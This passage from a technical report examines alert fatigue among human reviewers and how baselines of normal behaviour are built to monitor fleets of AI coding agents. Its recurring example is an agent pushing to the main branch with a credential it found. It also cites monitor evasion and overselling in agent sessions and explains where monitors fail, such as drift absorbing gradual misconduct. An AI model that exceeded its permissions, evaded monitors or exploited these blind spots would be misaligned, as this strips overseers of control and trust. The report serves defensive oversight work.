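Matching does far more harm when most alerts are false. A reviewer in the fleet who opened a random 4% of the day's 104 or so alerts would open four or five, and would find a harmful session about once every five days. If all the alerts look equally suspicious and one is worth opening, the others are too, as long as the reviewer has time to open them.

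To tell whether reviewers are matching or using judgement, however, a company needs separate response rates for true and false alerts. The overall rate isn't enough, because a reviewer who judged every alert perfectly would also act on exactly the share that are true. In Dixon's experiment, 56% of the false-alarm-prone aid's alarms were true, and students accepted about 67% of all its alarms. Those figures are fairly close, but the students weren't choosing at random, because they accepted 93% of the true alarms and only 35% of the false ones.

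### Air traffic controllers

The best-known evidence against the cry-wolf effect comes from a study of air traffic controllers at work. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts warning controllers that two aircraft might come too close. They used the aircraft's recorded tracks to work out which alerts were true and what the controllers did. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58%.

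Air traffic controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true, or that these controllers responded more slowly. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), a conference version covering five facilities, adds that facilities with more false alerts did not have more cases of aircraft getting too close. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

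That finding may explain why false alarms did so little damage. Controllers were already watching the traffic, so they could check an alert against what they knew and didn't depend on it to notice a conflict. When a conflict was hard to visualise, they relied more on the alerting system and complied with it less.

Reviewing an agent session is closer to the hard-to-visualise case. The responder wasn't watching the agent and may never have seen the ticket, so an alert gives them their first view of the session. The alerts also differed in accuracy, since about half of the controllers' alerts were true, compared with 4% in the fleet. And because the study compared existing facilities, other differences between them could have hidden an effect. The study is good evidence that skilled people can get many false alarms and still respond to true ones, but the conditions that protected the controllers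 may be missing from agent review. The same paper notes that earlier research had linked false alarms to cry-wolf behaviour in health care and systems monitoring.

Other air traffic studies show how hard it is to interpret an unanswered alert. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers didn't respond to most of the alerts it examined, many of them very brief. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts between airports and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances, based partly on how often and when controllers responded. That is reasonable if controllers' judgement is sound, but estimates that count a lack of response as evidence of a nuisance can't also show that controllers ignore only nuisances. A company would have the same problem if it assumed that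 every alert its reviewers closed was false.

In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from West African airspace and judged 313 of them false. The paper warns of a cry-wolf effect if such alerts sound the same as more reliable ones. Similarly, if a monitor has one noisy rule and one accurate rule that send alerts to the same queue with the same label, reviewers may come to distrust both.

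### What the "99%" means to security analysts

SOC analysts are closer to reviewers of agents, since they also read records of events they didn't witness. Alahmadi and colleagues first surveyed 20 practitioners online and used the results to plan their interviews. Fourteen agreed that their tools often produced false positives, 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming, and 18 thought that a person had to take part in judging alerts.

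The "99%" in the paper's title comes from an interview with a lead analyst, who said that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives" and that the team still had to look at them. That was one person's impression of one centre. In the survey, one respondent said that one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, while another said 50 in 200 were. Alahmadi and colleagues attribute most of the 99% to benign triggers, so the figure doesn't measure how often detectors malfunction.

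Analysts often complained about the effort of finding out why an alert had fired. Some commercial tools gave a one-sentence description and kept their detection logic secret. One incident responder said he couldn't have much respect for a tool that gave no explanation for its alerts. One customer sold a product called a drop table, and each sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The analysts could not switch the rule off because it might one day detect a real attack.

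Security firms that monitor other companies' networks can be fined or look incompetent if they overlook something, so their analysts tended to pass on anything suspicious, which added to the false alarms. A company that punished reviewers for every missed session but never counted wasted investigations would probably encourage the same habit.

Alahmadi and colleagues used the interviews to derive five properties that an alarm should have. The examples in the last column apply them to the token session.

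| Property | What analysts need | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | A specific detection rule based on signs that don't keep changing | The rule looks for use of a credential the user didn't supply, and not just for the word "token" |
| Explainable | A reason for the alarm that a person can check | The report points to the file that held the token and to the push |
| Analytical | Help with the questions an analyst would ask next | The responder can look up whether the change has shipped |
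| Contextual | Facts about the organisation and its work | The alert includes the ticket and the rule on code review |
| Transferable | A detector that adapts to each organisation | The company can specify which teams may push directly |

The properties are sensible and fit what the analysts described, but the study didn't test whether analysts make better decisions when alarms have them. Most of the seven centres were in the security industry, and the researchers recruited through professional contacts. They were also responding to a disagreement in the research, since an earlier interview study had found that SOC staff didn't regard false positives as a significant problem. Benign triggers may explain part of the disagreement, because an analyst who thinks a tool is working as designed may not call its unwanted alerts false, even if they take up most of the day.

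### Correct verdicts without reasons

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested how well analysts judge alarms, which interviews about their opinions don't show. The participants were 12 full-time analysts at a European security operations centre. The test used six past cases, in which more than 30,000 logged events had produced 24 alarms. The analysts had their usual tools and 30 minutes to decide whether each case was a true or a false alarm and to explain why in their own words.

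| Case | Correct verdicts, out of 12 | Valid explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan for security weaknesses (false alarm) | 12 | 8 |
| Permitted traffic from developers (false alarm) | 11 | 1 |
| Attempt to contact an attacker's server (true alarm) | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connection checks (false alarm) | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated data on a wireless network (false alarm) | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script (true alarm) | 10 | 4 |

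Of the 72 possible verdicts, 60 were correct, or 83%. Only 22 of those 60 had valid explanations by the paper's count, although its case-by-case figures add up to 23. For the rest, the explanation was wrong, vague or missing. The gap was clearest in the case of the developers' traffic, where eleven analysts correctly called it a false alarm, some because it felt normal, but only one could explain what had caused it.

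The analysts' 83% accuracy is less impressive because four of the six cases were false alarms, so answering "false alarm" every time would have scored 67%. On the two true alarms, the analysts gave the right verdict 19 times out of 24, wrongly dismissed the alarm four times and gave no answer once. One label is also uncertain, because the paper's summary of the cases calls the Windows connection checks a false alarm but a footnote describes them as a true one. If the footnote is right, 54 verdicts were correct, or 75%.

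Some of the missing explanations may be due to poor writing or lack of time. The analysts had about five minutes per case and could not consult colleagues. Moosmann and colleagues cite an earlier study in which four analysts took a median of ten minutes per alert while thinking aloud, and got 36 of 40 right. Judging the explanations also took some interpretation, and the three coders initially agreed on 82% of them. The results come from one centre, and the researchers don't claim they apply elsewhere.

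Even so, the study shows a weakness in any report form that asks only for a verdict. Suppose a reviewer closes the alert on the harmless twin with the words "False alarm, agents push code all the time." The verdict is right, but the same reasoning would wrongly clear the token session. A company that recorded only verdicts would count this review as a success and have no warning that the reviewer might get the token session wrong.

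The form should therefore ask which fact decided the verdict and where it appears in the log. For the twin, that would be the ticket's permission to push (entry 1) and the colleague's approval (entry 387). A reviewer who can't find such a fact has learned that the verdict is a guess. A second reviewer can check two log entries much faster than the whole session. Finding and recording the fact takes longer than clicking a button, so a company with a small review budget might require it only for high-severity alerts and a random sample of the rest.

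Confident analysts didn't necessarily explain their decisions better, and one with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasoning. The best three compared several log fields, consulted the centre's list of computers and their owners, and looked for related events. Many participants complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or that list, and they had trouble finding it in time. A session risk report can help by quoting the log entries that the verdict depends on.

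### Measuring alert fatigue

None of these studies directly measured alert fatigue, the decline in attention that follows from too many alerts. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 119 publications and propose a formal definition. It uses three quantities:

- the share of alerts on which analysts make no decision
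- the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly label as malicious
- the drop in analysts' accuracy since the start of their shift, written as ΔQ(*t*) = Q(0) − Q(*t*), where Q(*t*) is accuracy after time *t*

By this definition, a centre has alert fatigue when at least one of the three exceeds a limit that it has set for itself.

The definition makes fatigue measurable, but it combines tiredness with a shortage of staff. In the fleet, one reviewer can handle 48 of about 104 alerts a day, so more than half would get no decision even if the reviewer never lost concentration. A second reviewer would clear most of that backlog but wouldn't make the first any less bored or more attentive. The drop in accuracy is closest to the ordinary meaning of fatigue, but it is also the hardest to measure, because somebody has to know the right answers.

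The survey found little evidence from working security centres. Few of its 87 core studies tested a system in real operation, and most used public test data or simulations. It cites the interviews by Alahmadi and colleagues for the claim that false positives make analysts' decisions worse, but those interviews recorded analysts' perceptions, not their accuracy. The survey also describes how analysts cope with too many alerts, such as suppressing whole categories or reading only those the tool rates as severe, both of which attackers can exploit.

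### Permission prompts for coding agents

The most direct figures on people who oversee agents come from permission prompts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks its user before running commands or changing files. Users approve 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's engineering post on auto mode. Anthropic cites this figure as a reason for offering a classifier that makes many of the decisions for users.

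Most of an agent's requests are harmless, so an attentive user should approve most of them. A high approval rate therefore doesn't by itself show that users have stopped reading the prompts. The table shows two invented users who each receive 1,000 prompts, five of them dangerous.

| | Attentive user | Inattentive user |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests approved | 930 of 995 | 925 of 995 |
| Dangerous requests approved | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
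| Overall approval rate | 93% | 93% |

The attentive user refuses every dangerous request, and she also refuses 65 harmless ones because she wants the agent to try something else. The inattentive user approves every dangerous request and arbitrarily refuses a few others. Their approval rates are identical, just as a perfect reviewer and a probability matcher can act on the same share of alarms.

The classifier's error rates are easier to interpret because Anthropic separates harmless actions from dangerous ones. The classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls and misses roughly 17% of dangerous ones. That is much better than the inattentive user, who misses every dangerous call, and worse than the attentive one, but we don't know which of the two a real user resembles. The 0.4% also can't be compared directly with the 7% of prompts that users refuse, because the agent can make many tool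 calls that never require a prompt.

People and the classifier probably make different mistakes as well. The classifier isn't affected by boredom, but it can wrongly label something in the session as consent, whereas the user usually knows what they consented to. A sensible system would send people only the requests that depend on consent or are hard to undo. With fewer prompts to answer, they might read each one more carefully, although that hasn't been tested.

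To find out whether users are fatigued, a company would need to know how they respond to dangerous requests in particular. These are too rare to wait for, so the company could plant safe imitations. For example, an agent might ask to push to the main branch with a token it found, while the software secretly blocks the push. If users approved 93% of such requests, they would not be telling dangerous requests from safe ones, but if they approved 5%, the high overall approval rate would be no cause for concern.

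The company would also need to check whether users approve more of the planted requests as the number of recent prompts grows, as they should if they are fatigued. Faster decisions alone would be weak evidence of fatigue, since people also get quicker as they learn to recognize routine commands. The clearest test would randomly assign some users to see fewer prompts, for instance by automatically approving harmless file reads, and compare how many planted requests each group caught. If the group with fewer prompts caught more, the number of prompts would be the cause.

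Existing experiments with agents don't answer this. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, half of the requests were malicious, so participants had good reason to examine each one. An engineer who has approved 150 file reads and test runs in an afternoon has much less reason to expect trouble from the next request. Better software may not fix the problem. *Knowing When to Pass*, a study of people who bet on basketball games with an AI adviser, found that people with a more reliable adviser were more willing to follow its advice not to bet, but no more willing to follow its advice to bet.

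Until companies collect such data, reviewers should be careful about treating an approved prompt as proof of permission. Suppose the engineer in the token session had approved a request to run a push command within a second of seeing it. The log would record an approval, but the engineer might not have noticed the token or the main branch. A session risk report should quote the prompt and include how long the user took to answer, so that the responder can decide whether to ask the user what they meant to allow.

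## How baselines of normal agent behaviour are built

A baseline is a model of what an agent normally does. A monitor with a baseline flags whatever departs from the usual pattern, so it can catch misconduct that nobody anticipated, without a list of harmful acts. But agents also do many harmless things that are unusual, so baselines also produce false alarms.

### Origins in computer security

Dorothy Denning set out the idea of behavioural baselines in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), which assumed that people who break into a computer system use it abnormally. Her model keeps a statistical profile of each user's activity, such as how often they log in and which files they open, and reports activity that deviates from the profile.

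Nine years later, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, applied the idea to programs. A program acts on its computer through system calls, which ask the operating system to do things such as open or read a file. Forrest and colleagues recorded which calls normally follow which within a few steps. Suppose a normal run consists of these eight calls:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

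The method records which calls come one, two and three places after each call, then looks for unrecorded pairs in a new run. In one example, replacing the second "mmap" with "open" makes four of the run's 18 pairs new, a mismatch rate of 22%.

The main test used sendmail, a program that delivers email. The researchers sent 112 messages designed to cover as many normal uses as possible. These produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 different entries in the database, almost all of which appeared within the first 3,000 calls. Successful attacks had mismatch rates of 0.3% to 4.2%. A harmless fault, in which two accounts forwarded mail to each other in a loop, had a rate of 1.8%. A threshold low enough to catch the weakest attack would therefore also have flagged the fault.

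Agents are harder to profile than programs because an agent chooses each step as it goes, while a program's code largely fixes the order of its calls. Forrest and colleagues also expected to miss an intruder who used somebody else's account, because the programs would run normally. The token session poses the same problem, since the agent used ordinary tools with a credential nobody had given it.

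### Building a baseline for a fleet of agents

To build a baseline, a company chooses which sessions to compare and what to measure. It then collects clean sessions over a period, fits a model to them, sets a threshold, and updates the baseline as its agents change.

The comparison group should contain sessions by the same agent, on the same type of task, with the same permissions. Pushing to the main branch is routine for an agent that publishes releases but odd for one that fixes tests. The link between session length and failure can also vary by task. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested customer-service agents and found that failing agents worked longer than successful ones on airline tasks, but slightly less on retail tasks.

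Narrow groups can have too little data. If the fleet's 10,000 daily sessions were split evenly among 20 teams, ten types of task and five sets of permissions, each of the 1,000 groups would get ten sessions a day. A group would take 220 days to collect the 2,200 harmless sessions needed to set a threshold with a false-positive rate of 0.045%. An older solution is to keep profiles at several levels. SRI's intrusion-detection system, NIDES, learned what was normal for individual users, groups, remote machines and the system as a whole. A company could similarly compare a team's test-fixing sessions with those of all test-fixing agents until the team had enough history of its own.

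The usual features are the tools an agent calls, the files it opens, the network addresses it contacts, the credentials it uses, and the order and number of its actions. The level of detail matters as much as the choice of feature. The push in the token session looks like dozens of other steps if the log records only "ran a command", but it stands out if the log records "pushed to main with a credential found in a file". Too much detail makes every session look new, because agents rarely edit the same lines twice. Volume is a weak sign by itself, and Levine and colleagues advise against raising a security alert only because an agent's cost or token use has jumped.

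Clean sessions can come from staged runs or from everyday use. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) used both in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, running programs through as many normal uses as they could and also recording programs in everyday use. Staged runs are easier to keep free of misconduct but may leave out things that real users do. An agent's behaviour also varies when it repeats the same task. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends measuring this variation by running a system repeatedly on one task with the same model version, settings, tools and starting memory.

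After fitting the model, the company can set the threshold by conformal prediction, using clean sessions that it kept out of the fitting. A model gives lower anomaly scores to the data it was trained on, so reusing those sessions would put the threshold too low.

*Nautilus Compass* (2026), a tool that detects when an agent drifts from its intended behaviour, shows one way to update a baseline. It gives each alert an identifier, and users label the alert true or false. The tool uses these labels to propose a new set of reference examples, then tests the old and new sets on the same cases to catch any loss of accuracy. It asks users first about alerts close to the threshold, where a label is most informative.

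### Frequency tables

The simplest model counts how often things happen. Suppose the company has 2,000 clean sessions in which agents fixed tests.

| Event | Past sessions with this event | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the tests | 1,980 | 99% |
| Opened a configuration file | 1,400 | 70% |
| Pushed to the main branch | 6 | 0.3% |
| Used a credential found in a file | 4 | 0.2% |

The token session contains all four events, and the last two are rare. Multiplying their shares doesn't give the chance of seeing both, because the events aren't independent. They go together because the agents' own accounts can't push to main. If all four sessions with a found credential also included a push to main, the true share is 4 in 2,000, or 1 in 500. Multiplying gives about 1 in 167,000, which makes the combination look more than 300 times rarer than it is.

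A reviewer can understand a frequency table at once. For example, a session risk report can include the line "Four of 2,000 similar sessions used a found credential." However, the table ignores the order of events.

### Transition probabilities between tool calls

A transition model estimates the chance of each action given the one before it. The surprise of a transition, measured in bits, is

surprise = −log₂ P(next action | current action)

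An action with a chance of one in two carries 1 bit of surprise, and each further halving of the chance adds another bit. In the token session, the agent fetched the ticket's comments and then pushed to main. Suppose the clean sessions contain 1,000 cases of an agent fetching comments, followed by these actions:

| Next action | Times seen | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Push to a working branch | 500 | 1 bit |
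| Edit a file | 250 | 2 bits |
| Run the tests | 249 | 2 bits |
| Push to main with a found credential | 1 | 10 bits |

The push has a chance of 1 in 1,000, and −log₂(0.001) is 9.97, or about 10 bits.

Adding up the surprise of every transition in the session would hide this result. The session has 200 tool calls, and so 199 transitions. If the other 198 average 2 bits, they total 396, and the push adds 10 to make 406. An ordinary session of 203 routine transitions would score the same. Scoring a session by its most surprising transition is better.

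The model also needs a rule for transitions that never appear in its data. Their estimated chance is zero, which would make them infinitely surprising. A common fix is to add one to every count. If there are 50 possible actions, an unseen transition then gets a chance of 1 in 1,050, or about 10 bits, and the push, which appears once, gets 2 in 1,050, or about 9 bits. But if the data contained only 20 comment fetches instead of 1,000, an unseen transition would get 1 in 70, or about 6 bits. With little data, the model can't distinguish a rare action from one that hasn't come up yet.

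A transition model estimates the probability of each action from only the preceding action, so it misses the link between the agent's use of the token and its discovery 173 log entries earlier. Modelling longer sequences helps but soon requires too much data, because 50 actions make 2,500 possible pairs and 125,000 possible triples. A solution that needs less data is to include the relevant history in the description of the action, as "found credential" does in the table.

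*SafetyDrift* (2026) instead includes the agent's history in the states, replacing individual tool calls with five levels of risk, from safe to violated. The levels reflect how much data the agent has been exposed to and how powerful its tools have become. From 285 labelled runs with 2,375 transitions, it estimates that an agent at the safe level has a 54% chance of staying there at the next step and a 32% chance of moving to mild risk. An agent at mild risk has a 13% chance of going straight to a violation. Five levels have only 25 possible transitions, so each has an average of 95 observations. With 50 separate actions, the average would be less than one. But the method needs runs that people have labelled, including runs that went wrong, so it is not purely a model of normal behaviour.

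### Distance between trajectories

Counting methods need someone to list the actions worth counting. Distance methods avoid this by turning the session into numbers. A language model can convert text into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that similar texts get similar lists. The monitor learns where the embeddings of clean sessions lie and flags sessions whose embeddings are far from them.

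Averaging the embeddings of a session's steps, the obvious way to represent the session, dilutes the effect of a single abnormal step. In a session of 200 steps, a step that is 100 units away from its usual place moves the average by only half a unit. Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, tried three standard anomaly detectors on averaged embeddings, and none scored above 0.69 on F1, a combination of precision and recall in which 1 is perfect.

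Advani had more success with a model that reads the steps in order. It compresses the sequence into 128 numbers and rebuilds the steps from them, but does so poorly if the sequence is unlike those it was trained on. It also compares the sequence with the task, so a sensible plan for the wrong task gets a poor score. This model reached an F1 of 0.88 on one test collection and 0.94 on another.

Naagarajan and Streif keep the steps separate. They record the agent's activations just before each action, which gives a list of *d* numbers, *h*. From successful runs that they trust, they calculate the mean, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, of each number. The score of a step is

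z = √( Σ((*h* − μ) ÷ σ)² ÷ *d* )

where Σ adds up the results for all *d* numbers. If there were only two numbers, one of them two standard deviations above its mean and the other three below, the score would be √((4 + 9) ÷ 2), or about 2.5. The models in the experiment had between 3,584 and 8,192. A run gets the score of its most unusual step, which avoids dilution.

A company that rents a model from another firm usually can't see the model's activations, so it has to build its baseline from text. Distances from the baseline are also hard to explain. A reviewer can't tell from a score of 2.5 why a step received it, so the report should at least identify the step.

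### Rare events in a large fleet

Ten bits of surprise is not enough to identify a harmful call when the fleet makes two million tool calls a day. If every action has just one harmless successor with a chance of 1 in 10,000, such transitions will occur about 200 times a day. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, as it was for the push in the token session, they will occur about 2,000 times a day. Actions usually have several rare successors, which multiplies these numbers. By comparison, the five harmful sessions contain about 15 harmful calls.

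Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. For half of all alerts to be true, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless call in 440,000, which corresponds to a surprise threshold of roughly 19 bits. The push has a surprise of only 10 bits, so the monitor would miss it. Rarity is therefore more useful as one signal for ranking alerts than for deciding on its own whether a call is harmful. Levine and colleagues similarly treat a departure from an agent's baseline as a lead to investigate, because it doesn't show that the agent crossed a security boundary.

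### Learned and stated baselines

A learned baseline describes what agents have usually done, while a stated baseline describes what the task and the agent's permissions allow. A stated baseline might consist of the ticket, the access list, and company rules such as "a colleague must read every change to the main branch unless the ticket says otherwise".

| | Token session | Harmless twin |
|---|---|---|
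| Learned: surprise of the push | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Stated: does the ticket allow a push to main? | No | Yes |
| Stated: does the ticket allow use of the token? | No | Yes |
| Stated: has a colleague read the change? | No | Yes |

The two sessions make the same tool calls, so only the stated baseline separates them. A distance model that reads the full text might score them differently, but the harmless twin could score as more unusual, because its ticket makes an unusual request for a direct push with a deployment token.

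*Detecting Shadow AI* reports a case of the same problem in practice, where an unapproved agent and a harmless program run the same script through the same shell with the same pattern of connections. Only the remote service differs, so rules based on behaviour must flag both or neither. The paper argues that authorisation depends on identity and policy and can't be inferred from behaviour.

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector that looks for signs that an attacker is using an agent's memory to steal data. In tests on harmless sessions, it raised an alarm whenever an agent recalled something stored and then sent a message, as an agent does when it looks up a deadline and emails it to its team. Theft would differ only in the recipient, which the detector didn't check. A list of permitted recipients could have let it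 distinguish the two.

Stated baselines have their own weaknesses. Someone has to write the rules down, and a ticket in ordinary prose needs interpretation. The ticket is also not always enough. *TraceAegis* (2025) notes that users can give instructions outside an agent's intended scope, so the company also has to specify who may authorise what. An agent can also misbehave within its permissions. If an agent that may read customer records suddenly reads 5,000 of them, it breaks no access rule, but a learned baseline is more likely to flag the change.

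*AgentGuardian* (2026) combines the two approaches by learning access rules from harmless runs. This saves people from writing the rules from scratch, but the rules are based on what agents did, not on what anyone decided to allow. For example, if the training runs included four direct pushes authorised by tickets, a learned rule might allow direct pushes without a ticket. A person should therefore approve the rules before they become permissions.

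### New agents and varied work

A new agent has no history, so the company can borrow the baseline of a similar agent, run the new one on staged tasks before release, and rely mainly on stated rules in the meantime. Naagarajan and Streif found that their scores remained stable with as few as five trusted runs. Five runs may be enough to rank sessions, but they are too few to set a strict threshold. If the threshold is the highest of five harmless scores, on average one in six new harmless sessions will exceed it.

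If an agent fixes tests in the morning and analyses sales data in the afternoon, a baseline that covers both makes almost anything look normal, and a push that should be flagged may go unnoticed among unusual but legitimate actions. Separate baselines for each type of task help, provided the company can identify the type reliably. It can take the type from the ticket before the session starts. Inferring it from the agent's behaviour would be risky, because an agent that strayed into another kind of work would be compared with sessions of that kind and look normal.

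### When the model, tools or prompts change

Switching an agent to a new model can suddenly change what counts as normal behaviour. The memory detector described above was tested with 13 models, and its false-positive rate depended on how each model normally behaved. Some models routinely recalled a stored fact before sending a message, which set off the detector.

The company may not know the model has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. It found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

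A monitor's accuracy can also depend on parts of the system other than the agent. In one test, Naagarajan and Streif kept the agent the same but replaced the language model that played the customer with another model. The AUROC of their text-based monitor fell from 0.805 to 0.547, close to guessing, while that of their activation-based monitor rose from 0.781 to 0.810.

One remedy is to replay a fixed set of tasks after every change. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, measures the share of cases in which two successive versions choose a different outcome:

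D = P(old outcome ≠ new outcome)

An outcome here is a type of decision, such as answering, refusing or asking a person. If the outcome changes in 14 of 200 cases, D is 7%. This may not be a real shift, because the same model can give different answers when a case is repeated. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that in earlier research, the same version gave a different answer on repetition 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. The company should therefore run the old version twice to measure how much its outcomes normally vary. D also misses changes within an outcome. An agent that used to push to a working branch and now pushes to main may count as "acted" both times.

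Live monitoring can catch changes that nobody announced. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes an update to the software behind a parking service. Before the update, the service's processor use stayed between 22% and 52%. Afterwards it often fell to zero or rose to nearly 100%. Three detectors had to agree before the system recommended retraining, and they agreed about ten minutes after the update. A shift may take longer to show in an agent fleet, because an agent's behaviour depends on its tasks as well as its software. Even with a ten-minute delay, about 70 of the fleet's sessions would be judged against an outdated baseline.

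### Misconduct in the training period

A learned baseline treats whatever happened in its training period as normal. Transluce's judge found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of public coding sessions. If 2% of 2,000 training sessions involved such evasion, the baseline would include 40 cases of it. At a 2% chance, each case would carry less than 6 bits of surprise, well below the push in the example.

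The threshold makes this worse. Suppose the company sets it so that the monitor flags the most unusual 1% of the training sessions. That 1% can include at most 20 of the 40 bypasses, and only if no other session is as unusual. The remaining 20 or more are treated as normal, and the monitor will accept similar sessions in future. More common misconduct is even harder to detect. Overselling appeared in about a third of the public sessions, so it would barely look unusual.

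Using only successful sessions doesn't remove the problem. Naagarajan and Streif do this to detect failed tasks, and their method still worked when about 30% of the supposedly trusted runs were failures. But the agent in the token session did fix the test, so a filter for success would keep that session, and the baseline would include pushing with a found token as acceptable behaviour.

A better filter first removes any session that breaks the stated rules. People then read a random sample of the rest. If they find no misconduct in about 150 sessions, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%. Reading that many takes 25 hours at ten minutes a session. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 sessions and 500 hours, so a small amount of misconduct is likely to remain in the baseline.

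### Gradual change

Baselines have to adapt, but one that adapts continuously can come to include slowly growing misconduct as normal behaviour. Suppose agents in 0.1% of sessions find access tokens and use them without permission, and this share rises by a fifth each week as the practice spreads through shared instructions. If the company refits its baseline weekly, each week looks much like the last, even though the share reaches almost 4% after 20 weeks.

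NIDES gave each record less weight as newer ones arrived. It measured a record's age mostly by the number of newer records, not by days, so two weeks of little activity would not erase a user's history. This keeps the baseline current but doesn't distinguish a new way of working from a new kind of misconduct.

The company can also keep a frozen copy of an early baseline and compare current sessions with it. A large gap between the frozen and current baselines is a reason for someone to check what changed. Before adopting an update, the company should test it on known cases of misconduct, including the token session. If the updated baseline accepts a case that the old one flagged, a person should have to approve the update.

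### Experiments with agents

Recent experiments show that baselines can detect unusual sessions, but their false-positive rates are far from what a large fleet needs.

| | Harmless sessions tested | False-positive rate | False alerts a day in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naagarajan and Streif | 64 | 10% (chosen in advance) | about 1,000 |
| Advani, Galileo collection | 250 | about 9.5% (calculated) | about 950 |
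| Advani, AgentAlign collection | 750 | about 4% (calculated) | about 400 |

Advani doesn't publish false-positive rates, but they can be calculated from the precision, the recall and the number of sessions. The last column assumes the same rates would hold in the fleet. They might well be higher there, because the detector's F1 fell from 0.96 on sessions of two to five steps to 0.87 on sessions of more than ten, and the fleet's sessions have 200 calls.

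Naagarajan and Streif tested their monitor on 660 runs, where it had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.716 for simply counting steps. On failures that produced no error message, its AUROC was only 0.624. With the false-positive rate set at 10%, precision was 25% if one run in 20 failed and 6% if one in 100 did. Those figures imply a recall of about 63%. At the fleet's base rate of one in 2,000, precision would be about 0.3%. The monitor was also designed to detect unfinished tasks rather than misconduct.

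A classifier trained on examples of harm can do much better on harm of the same kind. *AgentShield* (2026) gives agents fake tools as bait, so a call to one reveals that an attacker has taken control. It trained a classifier on these cases, using 30 features of behaviour such as the number and types of tools called. The classifier caught 99.1% of compromised sessions in held-out data and flagged none of the 525 harmless ones. It also did well on models it hadn't been trained on, again with no false positives. However, 0 in 525 is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.6%, or 57 false alerts a day in the fleet. The agent in the token session was also not under an attacker's control, so a classifier of this kind may not recognise its behaviour as harmful.

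AgentGuardian's learned rules caught 18 of 20 violations in two applications. They were also tested on 80 harmless scenarios, too few to measure a very low false-positive rate. Half of the harmless scenarios they wrongly rejected had unusually long inputs or processing times. The other half followed legitimate workflows missing from the training runs, which is the usual way a learned baseline fails.

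Few experiments test this failure properly. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined 11 detectors. Eight had limited tests under changed conditions, such as on tasks absent from the training data, and three had no such tests. Six had not been tested on a different benchmark or on new data from the intended setting, and the other five had only partial tests of this kind, such as ones with no harmless sessions. Advani's external tests have the same gap, with 3,986 sessions that went wrong and none that went right, so they can measure recall but not false alarms.

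The anomalies are often artificial. Advani had a language model insert wrong steps into good sessions, such as a search for new apps while an agent was arranging a customer's phone service. *TrajAD* (2026) made its anomalies by altering correct trajectories. This method provides a known right answer, but the altered steps may be easier to spot than an agent quietly exceeding its authority. Advani acknowledges the risk of circularity.

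In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why security teams used so few of the anomaly detectors that researchers had developed for networks. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding things it has never seen. They added that errors have serious consequences, good training data is lacking, normal traffic varies greatly, and detectors are hard to evaluate soundly. They also described a "semantic gap" between a detector's report that something is unusual and the operator's need to know what it means. Agents that record their instructions may narrow this gap, because a reviewer can compare an unusual act with those instructions. However, normal behaviour probably varies more for agents than for network traffic, since one agent can do many kinds of work.

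### Microsoft's risky-agent detection

Microsoft already offers a product with a learned baseline for agents. Its Entra service manages accounts and sign-ins for organisations, and agents can have accounts of their own. According to Microsoft, the service determines an agent's normal activity and then watches for anomalies. It lists six kinds of detection:

| Detection | Basis |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | What the agent usually accesses |
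| Sign-in spike | How often the agent usually signs in |
| Failed access attempt | What the agent has permission to access |
| Sign-in by risky user | The risk attached to the user the agent acts for |
| Confirmed compromised | An administrator's decision |
| Threat intelligence | Known patterns of attack |

Only the first two detections clearly depend on a learned baseline. The one for failed access attempts uses permissions, a stated baseline, but it would not fire on the token session because the server accepted the token. An unfamiliar-access alert might fire if the push involved an Entra sign-in, but it would also fire on the harmless twin. If the code repository checked the token itself, Entra would have no record of the push.

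All six detections run offline, so they can't stop the action that triggers them. But each contributes to the agent's risk level, which is low, medium or high, and Microsoft provides a policy that automatically blocks high-risk agents. A false alarm that raised the level to high could therefore halt an agent in the middle of legitimate work.

Microsoft's documentation gives no false-positive rate, and Levine and colleagues give none for the agents they monitor at Datadog. Nobody appears to have published field measurements of how often learned baselines raise false alarms on agents in ordinary use.

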